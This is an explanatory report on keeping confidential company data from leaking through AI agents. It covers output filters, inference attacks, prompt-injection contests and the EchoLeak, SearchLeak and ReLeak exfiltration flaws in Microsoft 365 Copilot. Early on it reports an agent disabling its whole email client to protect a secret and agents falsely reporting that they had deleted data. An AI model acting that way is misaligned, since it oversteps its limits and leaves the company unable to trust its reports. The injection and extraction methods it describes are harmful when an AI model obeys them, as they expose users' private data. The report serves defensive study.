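A permission list can't distinguish an affectionate joke from a humiliating one, or identify a remark in a meeting transcript that was meant only for the people in the room. Every recipient may be allowed to open the files that contain them. *CI-Work* includes gossip, complaints and family news among the things an agent should keep out of a business message. No company will write a rule for each, so a model that leaves them out most of the time is much better than software that never does.

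Judgement can also handle cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a facilities manager asks the agent to help order expensive new flooring for the northern sales office. If a strict rule keeps the plan out of the agent's context, the agent helps with the order and the company wastes the money. A sensible human assistant who knew about the plan might quietly ask the HR director what to do. An agent could do the same if it had a private way to reach the director and did not tell the manager why the order was delayed.

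But an agent can also go too far to protect a confidence. *Agents of Chaos* describes one that had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email client. It did not properly check that the sensitive information was gone. In other cases, agents reported that they had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. A company that relies on such reports may therefore be wrong about which data is left.

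An occasional failure may be tolerable for a low-stakes slip, such as mentioning a colleague's upcoming holiday. A single failure matters more for the plan, because one sentence in a message to all staff would disclose it permanently. The model also has to resist people who deliberately try to extract confidential information, whereas most of the tests above involved users who only wanted to get their work done.

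The HR director can often avoid the risk by not giving the agent the plan. The director could instead write a few lines on what staff may be told and which subjects to avoid, and let the agent draft from those. The agent would then have no plan to disclose. It might write something that contradicts the plan, so the director would have to read the draft, but that kind of error is easier to catch than a confidence disclosed in a careful paraphrase.

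## What can a check on the finished answer catch?

The HR director can read one draft before it goes to all staff, but nobody can read every answer an agent gives in a large company. An output filter is software that checks each answer and passes, trims or blocks it.

Filters range from simple searches for number formats to a second language model. Most published tests used prompts or documents, not agents' answers, so the figures below are only a rough guide to the filters' performance on answers.

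### Patterns for numbers

The simplest filter looks for text with a fixed format, such as the 16 digits of a bank card. Card numbers include a check digit calculated from the others, so the filter can discard about nine in ten random 16-digit strings. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 88% to 100% for rules that detect card, tax and identity numbers. F1 combines the share of real numbers found with the share of detections that are correct.

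Patterns miss anything without a fixed format. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 100 invented CVs containing 900 personal details. The software, which already had each candidate's name, caught 800 details but missed the names of all 100 referees.

A company can add patterns for its own formats. In *LLM-Redactor*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) added one rule that cut the share of employee numbers their software missed from about 80% to zero.

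### Matching known confidential text

A filter can also compare answers with the confidential documents. The software stores fingerprints of short runs of words from each document and looks for the same runs in the answer, which is quick. It can recognise a paragraph of the restructuring plan even though it contains no special numbers. This method would be well suited to catching the worst failures in Cyberhaven's test, where agents published entire confidential files. But somebody first has to specify which documents to protect.

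Exact matching can miss copied text that has been changed slightly. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) examined a filter meant to stop the programming assistant Copilot from copying existing code. The filter sometimes missed copied code because Copilot had changed the capitals or spacing, even when nobody had asked it to.

A check that compares the answer with protected text can ignore differences in capitals and spacing, but rewording is harder to catch. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), 100 of 200 samples leaked useful information. Exact matching found 88 of these leaks, and the other 12 gave away part of the protected content without repeating it exactly.

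### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and takes the surrounding words into account. It can learn that 16 digits are sensitive after "my credit card number is" but harmless after "your order number is".

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small model to find 12 kinds of identifier. They set its thresholds on 100,000 real chats so that each kind of identifier raised a false alarm in at most 0.1% of the chats. At that setting, the model found 97.6% of the card numbers in a test set covering eight languages. On a set of card, social security and tax numbers, it found all the English and Dutch examples but only 65% of the Hindi and Telugu ones.

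Such figures also depend on what counts as an identifier. The model found 92% of social security numbers in the same test set under Hsu and Berlin's definition, but only 24% under the test set's original labels, largely because those labels included numbers with nothing nearby to show what they were. A company comparing products should check which definition each supplier used.

Information that is sensitive because of its meaning is much harder to detect than details such as names and addresses. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) tested a detector that combined pattern matching with software that recognises names and similar items. The detector found 85% of those details but only 36% of secrets such as diagnoses and legal strategies.

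*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors in 25 languages. Presidio, a common open-source tool that relies heavily on patterns, found 7% of the most sensitive items, which included health details and criminal records. Two large language models, both now old, found 74% and 77%.

A company could train a classifier on its own secrets. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), a study of OpenAI's detector of that name, found that 100 to 500 labelled examples could be enough for another model to outperform the detector on invented personal data. But a company rarely has hundreds of examples of people discussing a particular secret, such as a reorganisation.

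### A second model as judge

The most elaborate filter uses another language model to check whether the answer breaks a written policy. This model can recognize that "the northern team won't need its lease after March" is about an office closure. It works better if the company also gives it the protected fact, but its records then contain the secret.

Ogundoyin and Ikram gave their judge the protected facts and tested it on 299 difficult cases that people had labelled. It found 30 of the 32 leaks and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 267 cases. The researchers chose its threshold using these same cases, so the judge may do slightly worse on new ones. In *MuPPET* (2026), a judge's verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 94% to 96% of 103 samples.

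A judge that doesn't have the protected fact depends heavily on how the company words its policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that looked up public health information and paraphrased it. A judge built on DeepSeek approved this under one version of a policy and rejected it under another with the same meaning. The second version put an exception for authorised sharing first, and the judge focused on that exception. So a company should retest its judge whenever it edits the policy, even if the edit only improves the style.

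### How long the checks take

These are median times for one text:

| Check | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 0.2 milliseconds | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Patterns with detection of names | 13–38 milliseconds | Yashwant and colleagues |
| Trained classifiers | 20–174 milliseconds | Hsu and Berlin |
| Rewriting by a small language model | 1.7–2.5 seconds | Agyemang and colleagues |

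Yashwant and colleagues compared their results with a typical model call of about nine seconds. Nobody would notice the extra time taken by the patterns or the name detection next to that, but they would notice the delay from a large judge model. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) tested a security tool in which one model call checked the request, another answered it and a third checked the answer. The median time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. A faster judge would reduce this, but if it has to examine the whole answer, users can't start reading while the model is still writing.

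### Why a good filter raises so many false alarms

Suppose the company's agents give 100,000 answers a day, of which 100 contain restricted content. A filter catches 95% of the restricted answers and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 restricted answers | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 harmless answers | 999 | 98,901 |

The filter blocks 1,094 answers, but only 95 of them, or 8.7%, contain anything restricted. In general, if a share *p* of all answers is restricted, and the filter catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alarms that are correct is

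*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Because *p* is so small here, *f* matters more than *r*. If the company cut its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be correct. Hsu and Berlin set their limit at 0.1% but applied it to each kind of identifier separately, so with 12 kinds the total false alarm rate could be as high as 1.2%.

The judge in Ogundoyin and Ikram's test had rates of 93.75% and 1.12%, close to those in the example. The test used difficult cases, so the judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary answers.

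Published precision, the share of alarms that are correct, can mislead for the same reason. *SafeGPT* (2026) reports that a company filter, tested mostly on synthetic data, caught 87% of violations with 92% precision. If half the test cases were violations, the filter would have wrongly flagged about 7.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would block more than 7,500 harmless answers a day at the example company.

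Running two checks in sequence can reduce the false alarms. A fast classifier examines every answer, and a judge examines only those the classifier flags. If the judge had the same error rates as the classifier and made its mistakes independently, the company would block 90 restricted answers and only 10 harmless ones, but it would miss 10 restricted answers instead of 5. In practice the two would often make the same mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

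### Why meaning is harder to filter than wording

An agent can reveal that the northern sales office is closing without using any words from the restructuring plan. It might translate a passage into Hindi, or advise the facilities manager not to renew the lease. It can also give a conclusion that appears in no document, such as the total severance bill. Wording that looks innocuous can also convey a fact.

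Removing sensitive words often leaves the meaning intact. Agyemang and colleagues tested texts that identified people through their circumstances, such as an executive whose spouse works for a competitor. After software removed names and similar details, a small judge model could still identify the person or organisation in 19 of 20 texts. After another model also reworded the texts, the judge could identify all 20. The sample is tiny, but the result has a convincing explanation, since the texts were about the relationships that identified people.

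It can also be unclear whether a vaguer version still counts as a leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram's software replaced "pending harassment lawsuit" with "pending legal matter", and their judge still flagged it. Flagging it would be right if the reader shouldn't know about any legal trouble, but too strict if the reader needs a general warning.

A sentence that is fine for the finance chief to read can be a leak if it reaches the analyst, and filters generally lack the permission data to distinguish the two cases, as Bhatt and colleagues observe.

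*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measured how much this matters. In one of its cases, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, though nothing in the file's name shows this.

In Wu and Gong's test, a filter that examined only content found just 40% of the violations, though 96% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 93.0% for a system that also had the company's records of people, documents and permitted audiences. The test was especially hard for a content filter because Wu and Gong deliberately left confidentiality markings out of the texts.

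Information about the reader also prevents unnecessary blocking. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared three filters on messages and tool calls in systems of several agents:

| Filter | Protected items that still leaked | Permitted disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Removes everything it detects | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Checks whether the recipient may have each item | 29.3% | 94.1% |

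The last filter left far more useful information in place, although only ten of the test scenarios included permitted disclosures. It leaked about as much as the blanket filter because both failed to detect some items. More than 95% of the last filter's leaks were items it had not detected, so it never checked their recipients.

### Why no filter can be perfect

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably enforce a rule about meaning. A rule about wording is easier, since software can always check an answer against a list of banned words. Their proof for meaning rests on three assumptions:

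- The model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as encryption, to its answer.
- The user may know how to reverse the transformation, and the filter can't find out whether this is so.
- If a text is forbidden, every disguised version that the recipient can reverse is forbidden too.

Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to some length *n*, and let *P* be the texts the filter permits. Suppose it permits text *y* and forbids text *x*. Some reversible transformation turns *x* into *y*, so *y* might be *x* in disguise, and the filter has to forbid it as well. This contradicts the assumption that *y* was permitted. Only two filters avoid the contradiction:

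*P* = ∅  or  *P* = Σⁿ

The filter must block everything or permit everything.

The proof's weak point is that it treats a possible disguise as an actual one. A company can accept a filter that blocks answers only when a leak is likely, and tolerate some mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that real models often make errors when they transform text, though tools that run code can help the models. They describe avoiding the problem by allowing only answers from an approved list. That could work for questions about the severance formula, but it would make a general assistant nearly useless.

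They also apply Rice's theorem to answers that contain programs. The theorem implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour is acceptable by examining its text. Strictly, this holds only for idealised computers with unlimited memory, but virus scanners face a practical version of the problem.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, reach a similar conclusion from limits on computing time. They assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to create but take a long computation to solve. For any model, they can then construct a second one whose outputs count as harmful but look the same as the first model's to any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model.

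The theorem shows that such models can exist but gives little indication of how common they are. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that some of the models in their proofs behave in contrived ways. They also choose the measure of harm to suit the proof, whereas a company usually has the document it wants to protect and can compare answers with it.

Both arguments matter most when someone is trying to get information past the filter. An employee who asks an ordinary question hasn't agreed on a code with the agent.

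### What refusals and citations reveal

A blocked answer can reveal a secret, just as a refusal by the model can. Suppose the analyst asks whether each of the company's five sales offices will close. If the agent answers for four of them and refuses for the northern office, the analyst can guess why. A persistent questioner could deliberately use such refusals to uncover secrets.

Citations can also disclose restricted information. A filter that checks only the text of an answer may let through a link to a document titled "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". Microsoft's DLP policy for labelled files can let such links through. The filter also needs to check titles, file names and web addresses.

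The remedy is for the agent to give the same answer whether or not the document exists. Declining every question on the topic would do this, but it would also withhold harmless answers. A more useful method is to discard the blocked answer and write a new one using only documents the person may read. The analyst then gets the answer the agent would have given if nobody had written the plan.

However, a second attempt delays the answer, and the delay may reveal the secret. Removing the forbidden documents before the first attempt avoids this, so the filter should rarely have to reject an answer.

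People who have a right to the information still need to know that something is missing, so the company can use permissions to decide whom to tell. The finance chief, who has permission to open the plan, can get a notice and a link, while the analyst gets no sign that the plan exists.

### Why filters are still worth having

Filters are good at stopping accidental leaks. Most of the leaks described so far happened while an agent was trying to finish an ordinary task, and nobody had disguised the information. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's test, protected items leaked 96.7% of the time without a filter, and even the weakest of the three filters prevented more than 60% of those leaks.

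Filters also work on data that nobody has labelled. If the payroll clerk copies the salary table into a new spreadsheet and shares it with the whole company by mistake, neither the permission list nor a label will stop the agent from using it. A filter can still recognise the spreadsheet's bank account numbers in an answer.

A filter also records what it flagged, who asked and when. A company can first run the filter without blocking anything and count the false alarms. Microsoft's Copilot DLP policies offer alerts and a similar simulation mode, but they act on prompts and labelled files instead of finished answers.

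The record also helps administrators find faults elsewhere. If the filter stops salary details from reaching the analyst, an administrator should find the source spreadsheet and correct its permissions. Otherwise, when the analyst asks another question, the agent may paraphrase those details in a way the filter misses.

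## How much can a persistent questioner get out?

Output filters stop many accidental leaks, but they are less effective against someone who keeps trying. How much that person can learn depends on who they are and what they can already access.

A curious employee has an ordinary account and asks many ordinary questions. The analyst in the example company might want to know what a colleague earns, or whether the rumours about the northern sales office are true. The employee needs little skill, because the agent does the searching.

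An insider who knows the system has the same kind of account but also knows roughly what the filter looks for and what the confidential projects are called. When an attempt fails, the insider can work out why and change the next one.

An outsider has no account, so they can't ask the agent anything. Instead, they plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read while it works for somebody else. They also need a way to receive the results.

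If the agent searches with the user's own permissions, the employee and the insider can get only what they are already allowed to open and what they can infer from it. An outsider who takes control of the finance chief's agent can reach everything the finance chief can.

### Working out what the agent never said

Suppose the sales department has ten people, and the company lets the agent give the analyst average salaries but not individual ones. (A strict participant rule would refuse even the averages, because the analyst can't open the salary table.) The average for all ten is 62,000. The average for the nine who have been there longer than a year is 60,000. The tenth person, who joined in the spring, therefore earns

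10 × 62,000 − 9 × 60,000 = 620,000 − 540,000 = 80,000

The company permitted both answers, and neither contains anyone's salary, so a filter that checks them one at a time would allow both.

Database researchers studied this problem in the 1970s, when statistical offices wanted to publish totals without exposing individuals. The usual safeguard was to refuse questions about very small groups. *The Tracker* (1979), by Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz, showed that a questioner can get around this safeguard by combining answers about large, permitted groups to calculate the figure for a small, forbidden one. In the salary example, the analyst asked only about groups of ten and nine. The paper found that suitable combinations exist in almost every database and are usually easy to find.

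In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim considered a database with one secret yes-or-no entry per person, such as whether that person is on a list of job cuts. The software reports how many people in a chosen group are on the list, but with some error. If no answer is off by more than *E*, someone who could ask about every possible group could recover all but at most 4*E* of the entries. In a company of 1,000 people, with answers off by up to ten, that means at least 960 correct entries.

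Nobody could ask about every possible group within a list of 1,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also found a method that needs far fewer questions. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than the square root of the number of people, the questioner can recover nearly the whole list with a number of questions that grows only a little faster than the number of people. For 1,000 people, the square root is about 32, so the errors would have to be roughly that large to prevent this. An employee could have another agent ask the thousands of questions needed.

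Questions can also reveal information that isn't numerical, which is most of what a company wants to protect. The analyst could ask which offices have training booked for the autumn, which are hiring and which will get new laptops. If the northern office is missing from every answer, the analyst has good reason to think it will close. This is only a guess, unlike the exact salary calculation, but a correct guess about job cuts can do as much damage as a leaked document.

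### What it costs to prevent inference

A company can limit which questions people ask. David Dobkin, Anita Jones and Richard Lipton calculated in 1979 what happens if every question has to cover at least *k* people and no two questions may share more than *r* of them. Isolating one person's figure then takes at least

1 + (*k* − 1) / *r*

questions. With groups of at least nine and an overlap of no more than two, the analyst would need five questions instead of two. The limit slows the analyst down, but it also rules out ordinary comparisons, such as the sales department with and without its new recruits. A daily cap on questions is easier to run, although it mostly inconveniences the people who use the agent most, and two colleagues can still pool their answers.

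Another defence is to make the answers less exact. If the software rounds both averages to the nearest 1,000, each could be off by up to 500, and the calculated salary by up to 10 × 500 + 9 × 500 = 9,500. The analyst would still know that the tenth person earns between 70,500 and 89,500, well above the average of the others.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith worked out in 2006 how much random noise is enough. Their standard, differential privacy, compares two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's record. Software *M* meets it with parameter *ε* if, for every set *S* of possible answers,

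Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

With a small *ε*, the software would have been almost as likely to give the same answer whatever that person earned. The amount of noise needed depends on the size of the group. Suppose the software treats every salary as lying between zero and 200,000. One salary can then move the average of ten people by up to 20,000. With *ε* = 1, the noise is typically about 20,000 too, which is too much for the answer to be useful. For 10,000 people, the noise is about 20, which barely affects the answer.

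The values of *ε* add up over successive answers. Fifty answers at *ε* = 1 give a total of 50, which guarantees almost no privacy, so the company has to set a limit on the total in advance and stop answering when a user reaches it. It also has to add the noise before the model receives the figures, because an agent with the salary table in its context can state the exact amount. Adding noise to figures doesn't protect facts stated in words, such as the closure of an office.

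A company could also record what it has told each person and refuse any answer that would reveal too much when combined with earlier ones. The analyst would get the average for the ten people but be refused the average for the nine. This interferes less with ordinary work than a general limit, but what people can learn depends on the order in which they ask. If the analyst needed the second average for a legitimate report, they could no longer get it after asking for the first.

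Refusals can also reveal the secret, as Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim showed in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Suppose the software has said that the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carol is 80,000, and the analyst now asks for the highest among Ann and Ben. If the answer is also 80,000, it doesn't reveal anyone's exact salary, so the software gives it. If the answer is lower, it would prove that Carol earns 80,000, so the software refuses, but the analyst can infer the same from the refusal. The remedy is to decide whether to answer using only the questions and the earlier answers, not the salaries themselves. The software then has to refuse in both cases, even though answering would be harmless in the first.

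Tracking also misses whatever people learn from a colleague or a printed report. With text, the software would have to judge whether three harmless remarks about training, hiring and laptops together reveal something they shouldn't, and no current product can be relied on to do that.

### How small chances add up

Many attacks on agents work only occasionally, because models vary in how they respond. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

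1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attack that works 2% of the time sounds like a minor risk, but 100 attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Other rates give these results:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The same arithmetic applies to filters. If a filter catches 95% of restricted answers and its mistakes are independent, a questioner who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one restricted answer through.

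Limiting the number of attempts therefore makes an attack less likely to succeed. If the company notices the failed attempts and suspends the account after ten, an attacker with a 2% chance on each attempt has only an 18% chance overall. The limit works better against employees, whose failures appear in the company's logs under their names, than against an outsider who can send the next email from another address.

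Attempts are independent only if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. If the agent always gives the same reply to the same question, asking it 100 times is no better than asking once. Repeated attempts also don't change whether a permission check is missing. If an outsider sends one email to 5,000 employees whose agents all run on the same model, the attack may work on a large share of them or on none.

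Attempts are dependent when an attacker learns from them, because later attempts become more likely to succeed. If an insider starts with a 2% chance per attempt but finds a request that works half the time, trying that request twice more gives a 75% chance of at least one more success.

### What happened when thousands of people tried

The largest measurements come from public contests with cash prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in March and April 2025 with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services. Roughly 62,000 of their approximately 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) made an agent break its rules. Every model committed every type of violation tested at least once.

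The organisers counted leaks of private information separately. Participants succeeded in 7.8% of sessions when they tried to get it by talking to the agent, and in 29.8% when they planted instructions in material the agent would read. These rates are higher than the 3.4% because a session could include several attempts. Planted instructions worked almost four times as often as conversation, at least against the models of early 2025.

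The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. A single attack made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks, most models failed in nearly all the scenarios. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the result applies to an attacker with a good collection of attacks, not to an employee casually testing the system.

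In a later contest, participants could attack only through planted instructions, and the agent's reply to its user had to show no sign of the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report about 272,000 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Agents that called tools, as an office assistant does, were more vulnerable on average than those that wrote code.

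The organisers gave participants more information than a real outsider would have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to aim for, but allowed only one turn, so nobody could build an attack over several exchanges. Many of the goals were harmful actions, such as hiding an urgent email, so the rates are only a rough guide to leaks.

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. But the attempts were far from independent. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios, but they broke it in 13. Participants could choose where to spend their effort, which explains part of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much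 harder than others. A company can't tell from an average rate whether its own use of an agent resembles a scenario that is easy to attack.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A single participant wrote a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. So an agent that has resisted many unskilled attackers can still be beaten by one person who finds an effective attack, and switching to another supplier's model may not help.

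Newer models resist planted instructions better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But in separate agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Those requests came from the user and mostly concerned computer security, so the tests don't measure how well the model keeps a company's secrets. They do illustrate that better resistance to planted instructions doesn't automatically make a model better at refusing malicious requests from its own users.

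### Attackers who know the defence

Contests test models more or less as their developers supply them. Companies that use these models usually add their own defence, and sellers of such defences often advertise attack success rates close to zero.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had near-zero success rates. Those tests typically used a fixed list of known attacks or automated methods that took no account of the defence. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed their attacks around each defence and used a lot of computing power. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

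Two of the defences added text to the prompt to keep the model focused on its user's task. Standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. A separate contest with over 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other.

Nasr and colleagues set out to test whether defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, and several of the 12 defences were designed to stop harmful content rather than data theft. A defence that fails their test may still deter a curious employee. But an insider who knows which product the company uses is close to the attacker they had in mind. Against that person, a supplier's result on a fixed list of attacks means very little, because the defence may not yet have faced a serious attacker.

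### Emptying a document store

Some attackers try to copy as much as possible of what an agent can retrieve, rather than a particular secret. Jiang, Pan and colleagues reported in *RAG-Thief* (2024) that an automated attack recovered more than 70% of the private material behind the chatbots they tested, some of which ran on OpenAI's and ByteDance's platforms.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested six extraction attacks against four defences on four collections of documents. Attacks that openly demanded the stored text obtained a lot of it, but blocking suspicious questions was particularly effective against them. An attack using harmless-looking questions avoided detection better, but it received paraphrases instead of the original text and obtained much less of the sensitive information.

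That trade-off gives a company some protection for exact account numbers, because someone who wants them has to ask in a way that a filter is more likely to notice. It gives less protection to the restructuring plan, which a paraphrase would be enough to reveal.

An agent adds another obstacle for an attacker because its model decides which tool to use and what to search for. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker can't control either choice directly, whereas a question to a simple retrieval system goes straight to the search. The paper also distinguishes attacks on document stores from attacks on an agent's memory, which can contain earlier conversations and users' preferences. A company that tests only its document search may therefore overlook the agent's memory, whose contents are equally private.

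These attacks are most dangerous when the agent searches under a service identity and a filter on the results is missing or faulty.

### Flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found several ways for outsiders to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers all worked for companies that sell security products, but Microsoft accepted their findings and fixed the flaws.

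EchoLeak allowed an outsider to obtain sensitive information from the applications and data connected to Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email. Fortune (2025) called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), waited until Microsoft had dealt with it before publishing the details in June.

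The SearchLeak attack required one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Taler (2026) reports in *SearchLeak* that the attack could expose emails, login codes, meeting details and files in SharePoint and OneDrive. The login codes are especially worrying because an attacker could use them to get into other accounts. One of Microsoft's safeguards cleaned up Copilot's answer, but only after the data had leaked.

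On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, collectively called ReLeak. The researchers came from the team that found EchoLeak, and that team now belongs to Cato Networks. As with EchoLeak, an email could cause the leak without the victim opening it, once the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). Microsoft's protections against prompt injection stopped none of the three. Cato reported them between 29 July and 20 August, and Microsoft fixed the last one in the middle of November.

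| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | June 2025 | June 2026 | December 2026 |
| What the victim had to do | Use Copilot as usual | Click one link | Use Copilot as usual |
| What an outsider could obtain | Data from applications connected to Copilot | Emails, login codes, meeting details, files | Confidential data that Copilot could reach |
| Exploitation | Microsoft said no customers were affected | Taler reports none | Cato knows of none |
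| Fixed | By June 2025 | By June 2026 | 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

No exploitation is known, which is reassuring but not conclusive, because an attack is hard to notice when the victim still gets a normal-looking answer. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak and ReLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but they also couldn't have closed the gaps themselves during the weeks or months before the fixes.

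Copilot's permission checks did not fail in these cases, because Copilot read only what the victim was allowed to read. It then let the data reach somebody else. The victim's permissions limited what could leak, which is another reason to fix oversharing. The same email could have exposed the handbook if it reached the analyst's agent, or the restructuring plan if it reached the finance chief's.

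### Limits that don't depend on the attacker's wording

Writing about EchoLeak, Willison (2025) described a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is vulnerable to the kind of data theft that EchoLeak made possible. A company can hardly keep malicious text away from an agent that reads incoming mail, but it can restrict which data the agent can read and how it can send data out.

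If software keeps the restructuring plan out of the search results because the user doesn't have permission to open it, no wording can make the agent quote it. The chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds is zero, so the chance of success over *n* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, is still zero after a million attempts. A model's judgement or an output filter may bring *p* down to 0.5%, but a patient attacker can overcome that by trying more times.

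Blocking destinations works the same way. If an agent can't send anything outside the company, an outsider can take complete control of it and still receive nothing. But this protection fails if the block has gaps. One of the ReLeak flaws let researchers send data out of a part of Copilot that runs programs and was supposed to have no network access. In SearchLeak, the data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot's security rules trusted, and that service passed it on. A company therefore has to check where each permitted service can send data, and test the block by trying to get harmless data past it.

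Restricting where the agent can send data doesn't stop a curious employee or an insider, who can read the answer on their own screen. To keep the restructuring plan from the analyst, the company has to keep it out of the analyst's searches. It also has to decide how many averages, dates and lists the agent may give out, because someone with enough of them can work out the rest.

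## Can the right to discuss something be revoked at once?

The controls described so far also have to work when permissions change, such as when the payroll clerk moves to another department or the board decides that agents should stop summarising the restructuring plan. A company can stop an agent's next read almost immediately if the document store checks the current permission list every time the agent opens a file. But many agents rely on copies of those lists, which can be hours or days old.

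### Three meanings of revocation

To revoke a clerk's access to a salary table, an administrator takes the clerk off the table's permission list. The agent should then stop giving salaries to the clerk but continue to help the HR director. An administrator can easily miss another group that gives the clerk access. If the clerk is in both the payroll group and a finance group that can open the table, removing them from the payroll group alone doesn't end their access.

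Cutting off the agent's credentials is a different measure, suited to an agent that an attacker has taken over. If the agent searches under a service identity, this stops the agent working for everybody. The clerk, however, can still open the salary table and ask another agent about it. Agents also pass work to helper agents, and Zhou and Zhang point out that a helper can continue after the agent that started it has changed its plan. The administrator therefore has to cancel the helpers' credentials too.

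A company can also withdraw a document from the agent for all users without changing their own access to it. Microsoft's DLP policies and Restricted Content Discovery both work this way. If the board objects to summaries of the restructuring plan, it needs this kind of control.

### What revocation can still stop

Suppose the administrator removes the clerk from the salary table's list at 9:00. Zhou and Zhang explain that the effect of a revocation depends on how far the work has progressed. If the agent hasn't read the table for the clerk yet, the new list can block it. If it read the table at 8:55, the salaries are already in the context of the clerk's chat, and changing the list doesn't remove them. Unless other software restricts their use, the clerk can get more salaries with a follow-up question. Agent memory and model weights can hold information for much longer.

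The agent may also have a request under way. If it asked the mail service at 8:59 to send the clerk a salary summary, cancelling the agent's token at 9:00 doesn't stop the message, because the mail service has already accepted the request. The company needs a way to cancel the request at the mail service. Revocation can't recall the summary once the clerk has received it.

Sometimes the company can't tell whether a message went out. If the connection to the mail service times out at 8:59, revocation stops the agent from trying again, but the first attempt may have succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request and the permission behind it until the mail service confirms what happened. Until then, the company should assume that the clerk has the summary. Blocking only exact repeats of the request isn't enough, because an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the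 summary into two messages or using a different tool.

### Where the delay comes from

The propagation delay is the time between an administrator's change and the moment it takes effect throughout the system. Tokens are one cause of this delay, because a document store can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the identity service that issued it. This is fast, but the store may keep accepting the token after an administrator has disabled the clerk's account. Microsoft's tokens last one hour by default, according to its *Continuous access evaluation*. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes but found they made its applications less reliable without eliminating the risk.

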